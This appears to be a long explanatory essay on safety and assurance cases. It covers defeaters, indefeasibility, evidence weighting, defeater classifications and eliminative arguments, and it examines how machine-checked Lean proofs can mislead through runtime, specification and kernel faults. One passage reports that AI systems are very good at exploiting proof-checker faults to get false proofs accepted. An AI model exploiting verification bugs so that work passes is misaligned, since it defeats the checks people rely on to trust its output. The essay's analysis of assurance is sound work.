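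### The light that works today

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the rules with a household light that an electrician has just installed. The top claim is that the light is OK. Three subclaims support this: the bulb is OK, the switch is OK and the wiring is OK. A side claim is that these are the only cases to consider. All four claims have support, so the top claim is true.

Somebody then attaches a defeater to the side claim, arguing that the three cases are not enough because the bulb, the switch or the wiring might be OK now but fail soon. Any one of these possibilities would sustain the defeater, so the team tries to rule them out. The bulb is an LED, which has a long life, so the claim that it will soon fail is false. But the team has no evidence yet about how long the switch and the wiring will last, so the claims about them are unsupported. The defeater is therefore unsupported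 too, as are the side claim it affects and the claim that the light is OK.

Nobody has found anything wrong with the light, but the investigation has shown that future failure is a legitimate concern, so the team rewrites the argument. They might redefine "OK" to mean that the light works now and should keep working for a stated period, given a stated pattern of use. The argument can then have one branch for the present and one for the future. The team moves the material they collected about the defeater into the future branch and marks the defeater as addressed. Bloomfield and colleagues add that in practice nobody would go to such trouble over the bulb, and that the team would accept at once that lights can fail and revise the case.

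The original list included every part the objector had in mind, but it covered them at only one point in time because nobody had asked what "OK" meant. Checking the list against a parts catalog would not have exposed this gap.

Suppose instead that the team had also shown that the switch and the wiring would last. The defeater would still be unsupported rather than refuted, because under the published rule for a step with alternative subclaims, the claim above is true if any alternative is true and otherwise unsupported. This is inconvenient but logically correct, since the three cases might not cover every way the room could go dark. A power cut would also do it, and the example never mentions the electricity supply. To proceed, somebody has to decide that the defeater is answered and manually mark it as addressed.

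### Closed cases and unasked questions

Bloomfield and colleagues have a vocabulary for the condition of a case:

| Term | Meaning | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Every claim has support that leads down to evidence, assumptions or accepted residual risks | Software can check the structure |
| Sound | The case is valid, and people have judged the justification for every step to be good | Human judgment |
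| Indefeasibly sound | The case is sound, and no credible new information would change that judgment | Human judgment, including about what nobody has yet found |
| Open | The case is unfinished, or has a defeater that nobody has refuted or accepted | Software can check |
| Closed | The case is not open | Software can check |

They also call a case deductively valid if its reasoning steps have no gaps, which is more than validity requires and less than soundness.

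A closed case has no open doubts on record, but this doesn't show that there is nothing to doubt, or even that anyone has looked. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that the tool treats every step as sound by default, and that people register disagreement by attaching defeaters. This saves developers from ticking a box for each step, and a defeater also records the reason for the disagreement. But a step that ten experts have examined and approved looks the same in the diagram as one that nobody has read.

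If nobody had thought about future failure, the case for the light would have been closed on the first day. The reviewer who raised the question improved the case by reopening it. An assessor who sees a closed case should ask how many defeaters the team raised and refuted, and who raised them.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to the most capable AI models, says that a case is incomplete until the team has dismissed "ALL potential defeaters" or accepted them as residual doubts. A team can do this only for defeaters that somebody has thought of. Bloomfield and colleagues leave systematic methods of searching for defeaters to a separate document, and they admit that a judgment of indefeasibility may rest on hazard analysis, "which can never be declared perfect".

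### Accepting a residual risk

Some doubts remain after any reasonable amount of work. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that can withstand two faults. Experience suggests that this is enough, but a third fault could still occur. The team could state an assumption that there will never be more than two, but Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to record the third fault as a defeater and openly accept it as a residual risk, so that readers can see somebody considered it.

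Bloomfield and Rushby sort these risks by the likelihood of the failure multiplied by its severity. A significant risk is above the threshold of concern by itself, and the team has to eliminate or reduce it. A minor risk is below the threshold, but many minor risks together may exceed it. For instance, static analysis often raises alarms that people have to check by hand, and any of those checks could be mistaken. They say that "10 might be acceptable, but not 100" of such risks. Negligible risks, such as those behind an analyzer's warnings about programming style, stay below the threshold even in large numbers. A finished case may contain only negligible risks, and minor ones whose total the team has kept under control.

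Some doubts can't be treated this way, however unlikely they seem. If the developers suspect that the subclaims of a step don't entail its conclusion, Bloomfield and Rushby require them to investigate and remove the doubt. Even when a doubt can be treated this way, its risk can be hard to estimate. A team may have good figures for how often sensors fail, but it can hardly know the consequences of a bug that a tired reviewer might have overlooked. For now, Bloomfield and Rushby rely on experts' best efforts to set the threshold and judge which risks exceed it.

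Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a case with accepted doubts can still be indefeasible, because the team has examined those doubts and consciously decided to accept them, so that no credible new information would change the decision. In their view, a case is not indefeasible when there may be doubts that nobody knows about, or known doubts that nobody has addressed.

This reply works, but on the strict reading it makes at most the decision to use the system indefeasible, not the top claim. Suppose the top claim is that the system has no fault that could cause a critical failure. An accepted residual risk is a way for that claim to be false that nobody has ruled out. Yet the rules give it the value false, like a refuted defeater, which allows the top claim to be given the value true. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves remark on the oddity of gaining confidence in the absence of faults by ignoring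 doubts that might expose them.

A more careful top claim removes much of the difficulty. Safety engineers use "safe" to mean that the remaining risk is tolerable, and the mere possibility of a third fault does not contradict that. But the claim then depends on the estimate of how often a third fault will occur. If airlines later find that sensors ice over in groups of three, the estimate was wrong and the case is defeated. The estimate therefore needs evidence and scrutiny like any other part of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby also derive an upper limit on the probability that a claim is false by adding up the doubts that the team has recorded, but the limit holds only if the team has recorded every doubt.

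### Seven categories of defeater

If reviewers are to raise the right doubts, a list of common ones should help. Gohar and colleagues, a group at Iowa State University, set out to compile one from published safety cases. They searched for papers from 2004 to 2024 and found many that contained parts of a safety case but mentioned no defeaters. After discarding those and adding arguments that they had written themselves for small drones, they had six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of the researchers independently gave each defeater a label. The team then merged overlapping labels until seven categories remained:

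| Category | What is wrong | Example for a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The reasoning is faulty | A fixed-wing drone managed this mission, so a four-rotor one will |
| Contextual | Conditions or people differ from what the case assumes | Strong wind drains the battery early |
| Evidence validity | The data or tests are unreliable | Tests of the maximum wind speed left out turbulence |
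| Requirements | A requirement is missing, wrong, unclear or out of date | The interference detector misses new kinds of radio signal |
| Structural | The design has a weakness | There is no backup transmitter |
| Adversarial | Somebody intends harm | An attacker jams the radio link |
| Uncertainty | Knowledge is incomplete, or events are random or unforeseen | Something nobody foresaw confuses the obstacle detector |

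The subtypes of logical fallacy come from an earlier classification by William Greenwell and colleagues, which includes circular arguments and the inference that a drone is safe because nobody has proved it unsafe.

Several of the examples are as much hazards as defeaters. A gust that drains the battery could bring the drone down even if there were no safety case. Gohar and colleagues distinguish defeater analysis from methods that trace the causes or consequences of failures, because defeaters concern weaknesses in an argument. In practice, their reviewers would find both hazards and defeaters with the same list. This is not a serious drawback as long as somebody then works out whether the argument, the drone or both need to change.

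Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that six arguments are a small basis for a general classification, that their categories overlap, and that a list drawn from published work may repeat familiar problems and miss new ones. They also worry that reviewers who follow the list may stop thinking beyond it. They tried the categories on another safety case of their own, for a system that decides whether drones may fly, and left studies with other users for later.

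The uncertainty category includes "unknown unknowns", so in a sense the list covers everything, but that entry doesn't help a reviewer decide where to look. A team can investigate whether its tests left out turbulence, but it can't investigate whether an unforeseen phenomenon will confuse the obstacle detector until somebody suggests what the phenomenon might be.

### Defeater Cards

Most of the same group then studied how teams record defeaters. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain that many published defeaters amount to "unless it doesn't work", without saying how it might fail or what would follow. They reviewed 46 papers, including some on documenting AI models and on software requirements, and derived 16 criteria for a good record. From these they designed a form with six headings: what, why, who, when, where and how. The form records which claim the defeater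 challenges, the assumptions behind the objection, who found it and by what method, what would trigger it, which component it concerns, and what the team has done about it. It also has space for the limits of the remedy and any residual risk.

One of their two worked examples concerns a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight and has to detect other aircraft. The safety case relied on the assumption that combining several sensors would let one make up for another's errors. According to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify errors they have in common. In two of eight test flights, the drone was late to take evasive action. The proposed remedy keeps the camera from pointing too near the sun, but some airframes can't use it, and the card lists the risk of missing an aircraft as unresolved. The card gives a later reviewer much more information than a note that the sensors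 might disagree.

The other example is a molecular program, in which strands of DNA carry out a computation. Filling in the card exposed an assumption about reaction speeds that was unstated in the original argument. The researchers also published twelve more cards, covering seven systems in various fields. The examples show that the form suits very different systems. But because the researchers wrote the cards themselves and have not yet run a study with users, they have not shown that people who use the form find more defeaters or make better decisions. They warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills in many cards about trivial objections and leaves out the serious ones.

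Even so, the cards record how people found each defeater, which a closed diagram does not. That record helps an assessor who applies the search reading. But the cards cover only defeaters that somebody found, so they would not distinguish a team that spent a month examining the radio link and found nothing from a team that never examined it.

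## What indefeasibility demands of each step in the argument

A team can't tell from a record of old objections where the next one will arise, so Rushby also restricts the form of the argument to leave fewer places where an unknown objection could apply. Every reasoning step must guarantee its claim, and all the uncertainty in the case must be confined to the evidential steps, where assessors can weigh it.

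### Why reasoning steps must be deductive

A case is indefeasible if no new information would overturn it. In an inductive step, the subclaims strongly suggest the claim without guaranteeing it, so they could all be true and the claim still false. Whatever made the claim false would be a defeater. Rushby describes accepting such a step as "admitting a 'gap' in our reasoning that can be filled by a defeater". An indefeasible case therefore can't contain inductive steps and must use deductive ones, in which the claim must be true if the subclaims and side claims are. People remain uncertain about the world, but that uncertainty can only be in the evidential steps.

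In the software example, the step from adequate testing to correct software had a gap of this kind, because a late change to the program could introduce an error after the tests. The team closed the gap by adding its side claim about versions.

The weak point in this argument is the word "can", because an inductive step may still be part of an indefeasible justification if nothing happens to fill the gap. The witness in the library reasoned inductively from "he looks just like Tom" to "he is Tom", yet the belief is indefeasible in the philosophers' sense because Tom has no twin. By forbidding all such steps, Rushby asks for something closer to infallibility in this part of the case, which doesn't follow from the definition alone. It is still a good working rule for an assessor, who doesn't know whether Tom has a twin, because writing down "Tom has no twin" gives somebody a reason to check.

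Rushby had reached the same rule before proposing indefeasibility. Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, begins with an inductive step from subclaims p₁ to pₙ to a claim c:

p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ SUGGESTS c

Some further claim, a, would make the step deductive:

a AND p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ IMPLIES c

If nobody can imagine what claim might fill the gap in a step, the step is a fallacy. If the team knows the claim, leaving it out is irresponsible. If the team believes such a claim exists but doesn't know what it is, they can't say how large the gap is.

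This is persuasive, with two reservations. First, a suitable claim a always exists, because "if the subclaims are true, so is c" will do, but adding that claim is uninformative. The repair is useful only if people can investigate a. Second, the team could have a rough idea of the risk without knowing a, for example if similar steps had failed in one out of fifty earlier projects. But Rushby could reply that such a track record is evidence, so it belongs in an evidential step.

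Deductive steps are also more practical to review. A real safety case is too large for anyone to hold in their head, so reviewers have to check it one step at a time, and they can check a deductive step on its own. With an inductive step, they have to decide whether the gap between its premises and its conclusion is negligible or is filled by another part of the case. If the gap is negligible, the step could have been called deductive. If another part fills it, the reviewers have to find that part.

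### Weighing evidence

Evidence about the physical world doesn't entail a claim, so evidential steps need a different test. Rushby asks whether the evidence discriminates between the claim and its negation, that is, whether it is much more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. The probability of the claim given the evidence doesn't show this, since that probability may be high only because people already believed the claim, even if the evidence added nothing.

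Philosophers have proposed many formulas for this, called confirmation measures. Rushby's example uses one that John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim published in 1952. If C is the claim and E the evidence, P(E|C) is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true, and P(E|not C) is the probability of getting it if the claim is false. The weight of the evidence is:

[P(E|C) − P(E|not C)] / [P(E|C) + P(E|not C)]

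The result is 1 if the evidence could appear only if the claim were true, 0 if the evidence is irrelevant, and negative if it counts against the claim.

Suppose a faulty program has a 0.30 chance of passing a set of tests, and a correct program has a 0.95 chance because the test equipment occasionally malfunctions. The weight of a pass is the difference between these chances divided by their sum, which is 0.65 / 1.25, or 0.52. The team then adds tests aimed at likely faults, and a faulty program's chance of passing falls to 0.05. The weight is now 0.90 / 1.00, or 0.90. A correct program's chance of passing is still 0.95, so the weight has risen only because a faulty program is less likely to pass.

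Rushby's example is a small model of how a specification, a program, a test oracle and a test result depend on one another. A correct program passes with probability 98.53 percent and an incorrect one with probability 33.07 percent, which gives a weight of 0.49. Rushby then adds a check that the specification is testable, similar to one that DO-178C requires, and considers only programs whose specifications do well on that check. The two probabilities become 99.45 and 13.33 percent, and the weight rises to 0.76. The probability that a passing program is correct rises only from 99.49 to 99.85 percent, because under the model's assumptions about 98.5 percent of programs were correct to begin with, so someone who looked only at that probability would conclude that the check was hardly worth doing.

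Rushby says that the inputs were "plucked from the air", and they don't quite fit the results. As printed, an incorrect program passes 5 percent of the time if the oracle is good and 30 percent of the time if it is bad, and no weighted average of the two can be 33 percent. The example is useful for showing that the quality of the oracle matters a great deal, but its exact figures are not useful.

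A high weight is not enough by itself to justify accepting a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine someone who draws a card from a pack and learns only that it is an ace. This evidence is certain if the card is the ace of hearts and has a probability of 3 in 51 if it is not, so the claim that it is the ace of hearts has a weight of 0.89, almost as high as for the improved tests. An assessor who accepted every claim with a weight above 0.8 would accept this one, yet it is probably wrong, since three of the four aces are not hearts. The example also shows a problem with deductive steps. The ace of hearts is red, so the claim entails that the card is red, but learning that the card is an ace is no evidence for that. The step therefore leads from a claim with a weight of 0.89 to one with a weight of zero. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that "ace of hearts" combines two claims, and a safety case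 needs evidence for each. Rushby also advises assessors to consider several measures and then use their judgment, which seems wise.

The measure can help a team choose further evidence. After a program has passed hundreds of tests, another pass would be unsurprising whether or not the program is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, such as a clean result from static analysis.

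P(E|not C) is the hardest number to estimate, because people have to imagine how the evidence could have arisen if the claim were false. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armor to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engines. As Bloomfield and Rushby retell the story, the statistician Abraham Wald realized that planes with badly damaged engines had not come back. The same pattern of holes would appear if the engines were the weak point, so it was not evidence for armoring the fuselage. Somebody who hadn't thought of the missing planes would have put P(E|not C) far too low and calculated a large weight for the evidence, with no sign in the result that a defeater had been overlooked.

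### Two kinds of list

Many reasoning steps divide a claim into parts. For example, a team may argue that a program will never halt with a run-time error because none of its components will. The team can be sure the list of components is complete because it built the program from them and has the build files.

Even with a complete list, the step is deductive only if the property carries over from the parts to the whole, given how they fit together. Rushby points out that an airplane isn't safe merely because its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. Sometimes each part needs a different subclaim. For example, a system will respond within 10 milliseconds if its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds and the mechanism connecting them takes at most 1. The condition about the mechanism is a side claim. Engineers can often prove mathematically that a step like this is deductive.

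Unlike a system's components, its hazards have to be discovered, and analysts may miss some. The step from "we have dealt with hazards 1 to 40" to "the system is safe" is therefore inductive. Rushby makes it deductive by adding the side claim that these are all the hazards. The subclaims and the side claim then entail the conclusion, given that a system is safe if its designers have dealt adequately with all its hazards. The evidence for the side claim is the hazard analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the team must consider hazards both individually and in combination.

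Rushby insists that "this is not a trick", and the deductive version does have an advantage. Its authors have to assert that the list is complete and say why they believe it, and a reviewer can reject their evidence. Nobody has to do this in the inductive version. But adding the assertion only moves the doubt from the reasoning step to the evidential step beneath the side claim, and doesn't make an overlooked hazard any less likely.

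Whether that is progress depends on how good the evidence for completeness can be. The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure can help assess this, although Rushby doesn't apply it to this question. Suppose a second team searches for hazards and finds nothing new. If the list is complete, the probability of that result is 0.95, allowing for an occasional false alarm. If the list is incomplete but the team's method usually exposes hazards of the missing kind, the probability might be 0.30, which gives the evidence a weight of 0.52. But if the method can't expose the missing hazard, the team will report nothing new just as often as they would with a complete list. Both probabilities are then 0.95, so the weight is zero, and further searches by the same method would add no support.

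Rushby wants doubts to fall in the evidential steps because people can manage them there, by running more tests or adding a different kind of analysis. More effort can reduce only some of the doubt about whether a list of hazards is complete. It helps with hazards that the method can find, but a blind spot in the method is a noetic defeater, and the team doesn't know whether it has one. The side claim therefore moves the doubt to a step where people can manage it better, but doesn't resolve it.

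### Exceptions that nobody can list

Some philosophers would say the problem is worse, because even the laws of physics have exceptions that nobody can list in full. Rushby discusses a version of this objection that Carl Hempel published in 1988. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature, but not if, for example, it is encased in something unyielding or someone is hammering one end flat. Hempel called such conditions provisos. If the list of provisos has no end, no finite set of subclaims entails that the bar will lengthen, and deductive steps about the physical world are impossible. Other philosophers, including Hempel's former student Frederick Suppe, disagree that this is a real problem for science.

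John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, met the same difficulty when trying to express common sense in logic, and called it the qualification problem. A boat can carry people across a river unless it leaks, the oars are missing, or any of countless other things is wrong. McCarthy's remedy was a form of reasoning in which a program assumes that nothing is abnormal except what its information implies. The program can then conclude that the boat can be used without ruling out every possible fault, and it withdraws that conclusion if new information reveals a leak. Such conclusions are defeasible by design, so the remedy doesn't help anyone who wants an indefeasible case.

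Rushby treats provisos as he treats hazards. The team states the ones it relies on, claims that they are sufficient, and supports that claim with evidence. Philosophers may call this hubris, and Rushby concedes that "in the abstract" nobody can be sure of having found every proviso. But an author who writes a deductive step is saying "this is where we make our stand", rather than allowing, as the author of an inductive step does, that there may be other conditions.

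The reply is stronger than it may look, because a safety case has to cover much less than a law of nature. Hempel's law is supposed to hold for every metal bar, while an engineer only has to show that nothing will obstruct one bar in one machine. The engineer can also change the surroundings to fit the list, for example by putting a guard around the bar to keep hammers away. The reply is weaker where the team can't control the surroundings. It also doesn't cover a proviso that nobody knows about, so it supports the search reading of indefeasibility but not the strict one.

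The completeness claim also needs some content. "The bar will expand unless something prevents it" has no exceptions, but only because it rules nothing out. Similarly, a team could make any step deductive by adding the side claim that nothing else will go wrong. Reviewers should reject such a claim unless the team can explain what it looked for and how.

### The case for "presumably"

Many people who write about safety cases think deductive steps are the wrong goal. They often cite the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who argued in 1958 that everyday arguments don't resemble proofs. In his best-known example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably he is a British subject, unless both his parents were foreigners or he has become an American. The word "presumably" shows how strong the conclusion is, and the "unless" clause lists the exceptions.

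An argument like this is easy to convert into Rushby's form. The exceptions become side claims: Harry's parents were not both foreigners, he has not become an American, and there are no other exceptions. For nationality, somebody can check the last claim by reading the law, which is complete by construction, much like a list of program components. The two approaches differ in substance only when nobody can look up the exceptions. Toulmin's "presumably" then allows for unlisted exceptions, whereas Rushby wants a claim that there are none. Rushby thinks Toulmin's method may suit ethics or religion, where people disagree about basic principles, but not engineering. That distinction is too simple, since lawyers and doctors also reason with "presumably" and agree on most of their principles.

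Rushby reports that Cassano, Maibaum and Grigorova think the arguments in safety cases can't be deductive because the systems are too complex and the world too uncertain, and that *Software Assurance in an Uncertain World* (Chechik and colleagues, 2019) takes the same view. Rushby "emphatically" rejects it, arguing that the whole purpose of a safety case is to manage complexity and uncertainty. If uncertainty can lie anywhere in the argument, reviewers have no standard for deciding how much a step may contain.

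Rushby seems to be right about how to review a case, and the critics about what a finished case establishes. Rushby agrees that "from a strict viewpoint, all assurance cases must be inductive", because nobody is omniscient. Rushby also admits that thin evidence can be described in two ways. Forty tests might be weak evidence that a program is correct, which puts the doubt in the evidential step. Or they might be strong evidence that it is correct on the inputs tested, which only suggests that it is correct in general, so the doubt falls in the reasoning step. Rushby prefers the first description on openly "pragmatic" grounds, because reviewers have a rigorous way to check deductive steps but not inductive ones.

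The rule has also become less strict. Rushby always allowed teams to treat steps as inductive while developing the case, as long as they were deductive at the end. Bloomfield and Rushby now accept that some steps in a finished case may not be deductive, and ask for an argument that is "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". The team has to cover each exception with a justified assumption or accept it as a residual risk. This is more realistic, but it is in some tension with their requirement that developers remove any suspicion that a step's subclaims don't entail its conclusion.

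### Long cases and nuisance objections

Considering every possible defeater could take a lot of time, much of it spent on objections that turn out not to defeat the argument. Rushby replies that if a case is indefeasible, people can dismiss such objections quickly, because the case already contains the reasons. This is true of a finished case, but a team has to consider the objections before it has one.

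Authors may also pad the argument with material "just in case". Rushby's remedy is good management, with somebody checking each proposed defeater for relevance before it goes in. Rushby also blames inductive steps for the padding. When nobody knows how large the gap in such a step is, authors add "confidence claims", which are meant to make the step more convincing but don't close the gap. Richard Hawkins and colleagues complained that this led to "voluminous, rambling, ad infinitum arguments". In a deductive step, a reviewer can at least test whether a subclaim is needed by crossing it out and checking whether the others still entail the claim. But this test doesn't limit how many hazards to list or how much evidence of completeness to collect, and those could easily fill most of the document.

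Reviewers could also abuse the standard by raising one far-fetched objection after another, which Rushby calls "nuisance" defeaters. Rushby expects these to become easier to discard as the team becomes more confident that it has recognized every defeater, because the team can rely on answers already on record.

This advice could invite dogmatism. A team can reasonably look up the recorded answer to an objection, but it would make the mistake in Kripke's dogmatism paradox if it dismissed the objection because it was confident that its list was complete. The objection may be evidence that the list is incomplete. Rushby relies on the recorded answers, so he probably intends the reasonable policy, but a team with a deadline might remember only that the case is nearly finished and dismiss objections as a nuisance.

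Even a careful reviewer can mistake a new objection for an old one. For example, a pilot might report that three airspeed sensors iced over at once, when the safety case already has an entry on icing. The recorded answer is that each sensor has a heater and the aircraft can tolerate two failures. A reviewer who reads only the entry's heading will mark the report as a duplicate, although it contradicts that answer. So whoever dismisses an objection as a duplicate should have to identify the earlier answer and show that it covers the details of the new objection. That person should preferably not be an author of the case, because Bloomfield and colleagues regard "vigorous and skeptical debate" as the best defense against confirmation bias.

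### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Formal verification comes closest to satisfying Rushby's demands. A computer checks every step of the proof, so there should be no gaps. But the proof is only one piece of evidence in a safety case, and inferring that the software is safe because the proof checker accepted the proof depends on further side claims, some of which recent failures have revealed.

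In 2026, ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used data compression program, and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. One of their main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had an AI agent run it on malformed input. In about 105 million runs, the agent found no memory faults in the program's own code. This is impressive evidence for the verified part, because such tests often expose memory faults in ordinary software.

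The agent did find two faults elsewhere. The part that reads archive files had no proofs, and a 156-byte file listed as containing several exabytes of data crashed the program. The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. When a program requested an enormous block of memory, the runtime added 24 bytes to the size, the total exceeded the largest number it could represent, and the program received a block of about 23 bytes. The proofs relied on the assumption that the runtime worked. A list that is complete by construction can therefore still be too short if it covers only the components that the team wrote and omits the ones they depend on.

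The specification can also be wrong, and a proof that a program meets a faulty specification is worth little. Symbolic Software (2026) reported two errors in the mathematical specification behind a verified encryption library, and one in a correctness proof that the library's documentation called complete. The firm was in a public dispute with the library's maker, Cryspen, which had written that nobody had found bugs in the verified code. Perhaps more often, a specification is too weak. If it requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it. Proofs and Intuitions (2026) describes a test that found 10 percent of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code to be too weak. Ji, in a thesis at the University of Waterloo, looks for such gaps by altering a program and checking whether the altered version still meets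 the specification. If it does, the method uses the program's tests to infer whether the gap was intentional.

Finally, the checker itself can be wrong. Lean relies on a small core program, the kernel, to check every proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Both the kernel and Nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), the disproof exploited a fault in the kernel and an unrelated fault in Nanoda. On July 22, Lean's developers released a fix for another kernel fault, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from an AI model, according to Lean's notes. Other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had such faults too, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges.

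Two independent checkers protect well against honest mistakes, which are unlikely to trigger bugs in both, but less well against someone who knows a bug in each and writes a proof to exploit them. P(E|not C) in the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure therefore depends on who wrote the proof and why. Honest authors of earlier Lean proofs have little reason to panic, but Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, advises anyone who uses Lean for critical work to recheck existing proofs with a corrected kernel. Brossard quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, as saying, "This is going to keep happening," because AI systems are very good at exploiting these faults.

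An assessor could turn these failures into side claims that the specification is right, the proofs cover all the code, the runtime is reliable and the kernel is sound. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct. The fault this time was in a low-level function for cutting up text, not in the kernel.

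## Arguing by elimination when the list may be incomplete

An assessor who knows how machine-checked proofs have misled people can check for each of those past failures. Some engineers build a whole safety argument this way, listing the reasons a claim might be false and ruling them out one at a time. Their confidence in the claim comes only from the doubts they have removed. Such an argument is called eliminative, and its strength is limited by how complete its list of doubts is.

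### From Bacon to Cohen

Francis Bacon recommended elimination as a scientific method in 1620. To find out what heat is, he collected cases where heat is present (such as sunlight and lightning), similar cases where it is absent, and cases where it varies in degree. The investigator then rejects any explanation that doesn't fit, such as a property that stays constant while the heat rises and falls. Bacon thought little of just piling up favorable examples, since even a large number may all come from the same narrow range of conditions.

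Starting in the 1970s, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen turned this idea into a system of grades. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, explains it with Cohen's example of Karl von Frisch's work on bees. Von Frisch put sugar on blue cardboard and tested whether bees would come back to it. Bees that came back might be seeing the color, but they could also be recognizing a shape or a smell, so von Frisch varied those too.

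In Cohen's system, each field of research has a list of variables that have refuted at least one hypothesis there, with the most dangerous variable first. The first test varies the first variable, the second test varies the first two, and so on. If a hypothesis passes every test up to test i out of n, its grade is i|n. Repeating a test can lower the grade by exposing an earlier mistake, but can't raise it, because the hypothesis hasn't faced any new circumstances.

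These grades are ranks, like places in a race. A hypothesis with a higher grade has better support than one with a lower grade, but nobody can say how much better, and grades from different fields can't be compared. Cohen rejected the idea of simply counting the tests a hypothesis had passed, partly because some variables matter more than others. For a hypothesis about birds' plumage, for instance, whether the birds are mating is perhaps more relevant than the temperature.

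### Counting doubts

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, brought elimination to safety cases in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*. They treat defeaters as the reasons for doubt. If a team has identified n defeaters and eliminated i of them, its confidence in the claim is i|n, read as "i out of n". A score of 0|n means that the team hasn't removed any doubts yet, not that the claim is false. The score can't be reduced like a fraction, because 2|4 leaves two doubts and 1|2 leaves one.

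Goodenough and colleagues' main example is a program with four blocks of code. They consider only errors that make a block fail every time it runs. A single test runs blocks 1, 2 and 4 without trouble, so the score for the claim that no block has such an error goes from 0|4 to 3|4. If each block has a one in a thousand chance of containing such an error, the test raises the probability that the program has none from 99.6 percent to 99.9 percent, which makes the test seem hardly worth running. They prefer their score because it shows what the test achieved. Repeating the test would not improve the score, since it would remove no further doubt.

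They also show that the score depends on how the team divides up its doubts. The program has two routes, one through blocks 1, 2 and 4 and the other through blocks 1, 3 and 4. If the team lists one doubt per route instead of one per block, the same test gives a score of 1|2. In both versions, only block 3 remains in doubt. They therefore warn against comparing scores from different arguments.

But the score can also mislead people about a single argument. Suppose a team lists ten reasons to doubt that an infusion pump delivers the right dose and rules out nine of them, for a score of 9|10. The team then shows its work to some nurses and repair technicians, who think of ten more reasons that nobody has investigated. The score falls to 9|20, even though the pump is as safe as before and the team now knows more about it. A competitor that makes an identical pump but never asked any nurses still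 has 9|10, and seems to have the better case.

In later work the three researchers advise tracking the number of remaining doubts rather than the total. That number is useful for planning, but in this example it has risen from one to eleven, so it too penalizes the team that searched harder. If the team rules out all ten new doubts, its score will be 19|20. The competitor could get the same score by thinking up ten silly doubts and dismissing them. Something like this can happen even when nobody is dishonest. Graydon imagines a list that counts the doubt that the testers used the wrong version of the software equally with the doubt that a stray memory error corrupted the test report while somebody was typing it.

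The score therefore measures how far a team has worked through its own list. It takes no account of how much each doubt matters or how well it was answered, and a doubt that nobody has raised can't affect it. Graydon adds that the count lacks the features that made Cohen's grades meaningful. Cohen put the tests in order and made each one include the tests before it, so a higher grade always meant better support. When the doubts have no order, a case with 9|10 may be weaker than one with 8|10. Graydon found no studies showing that the count was useful in practice, and recommended at least giving it a different name from Cohen's grades.

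*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein) analyzes the keypad of a medical device. Its argument lists three ways the design could cause wrong entries: a user might press two keys at once, users might read the markings differently, or one press might register twice. It then lists another defeater, that the team has not identified all the relevant design errors. It is right to include this doubt, but the tally counts it as one item, equal to the doubt about double registration, although it covers every error that anyone might have overlooked.

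### The premise that needs a complete list

Written out in full, an eliminative argument about the keypad looks like this:

- The keypad has fault A, fault B or fault C, or it has no fault.
- It does not have fault A.
- It does not have fault B.
- It does not have fault C.
- Therefore, it has no fault.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion must be true. But suppose the keypad has a key that sticks, a fault that isn't on the list. The keypad would pass every test for A, B and C, but the first premise would be false. Without that premise, the argument is invalid, because the other three premises are true of this keypad and the conclusion is false. So the team can rely on the argument only if it has good reason to think the list is complete.

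People can easily leave out the first premise without noticing. Without it, the argument is that the keypad is fine because each of the faults would make it defective and it has none of them. This is denying the antecedent again, the mistake Bloomfield and colleagues warn against. The conclusion follows only if the listed faults are the only ones that could make the keypad defective, which is harder to show than that each of them would.

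Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, says that an eliminative argument "identifies all sources of doubt". This must describe an aim, because the 2012 report by Goodenough and colleagues says in a footnote that "we will never be able to identify all potential defeaters", and that the best anyone can hope for is to find as many as is reasonable. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that most people find it disturbing at first that there are always more doubts to raise. They reply that engineers have always had to stop somewhere, and that the method makes it easier to see where they stopped. This is a fair defense of the method on the search reading of indefeasibility, provided that the search was good, but they have conceded that the method cannot establish indefeasibility on the strict reading.

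### The catch-all hypothesis

Anyone can make a list exhaustive by adding "or some other fault". In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony discussed a similar item in lists of scientific theories, which he called the catch-all hypothesis. The probability of a theory given some evidence depends on how likely that evidence would be if each rival theory were true, including the unknown rivals covered by the catch-all. But nobody can work out what an unknown theory predicts. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon thought that doing so would require predicting the future course of science. Shimony suggested assigning no definite number to the catch-all, so that the probabilities of the known theories hold only on the assumption that one of them is true.

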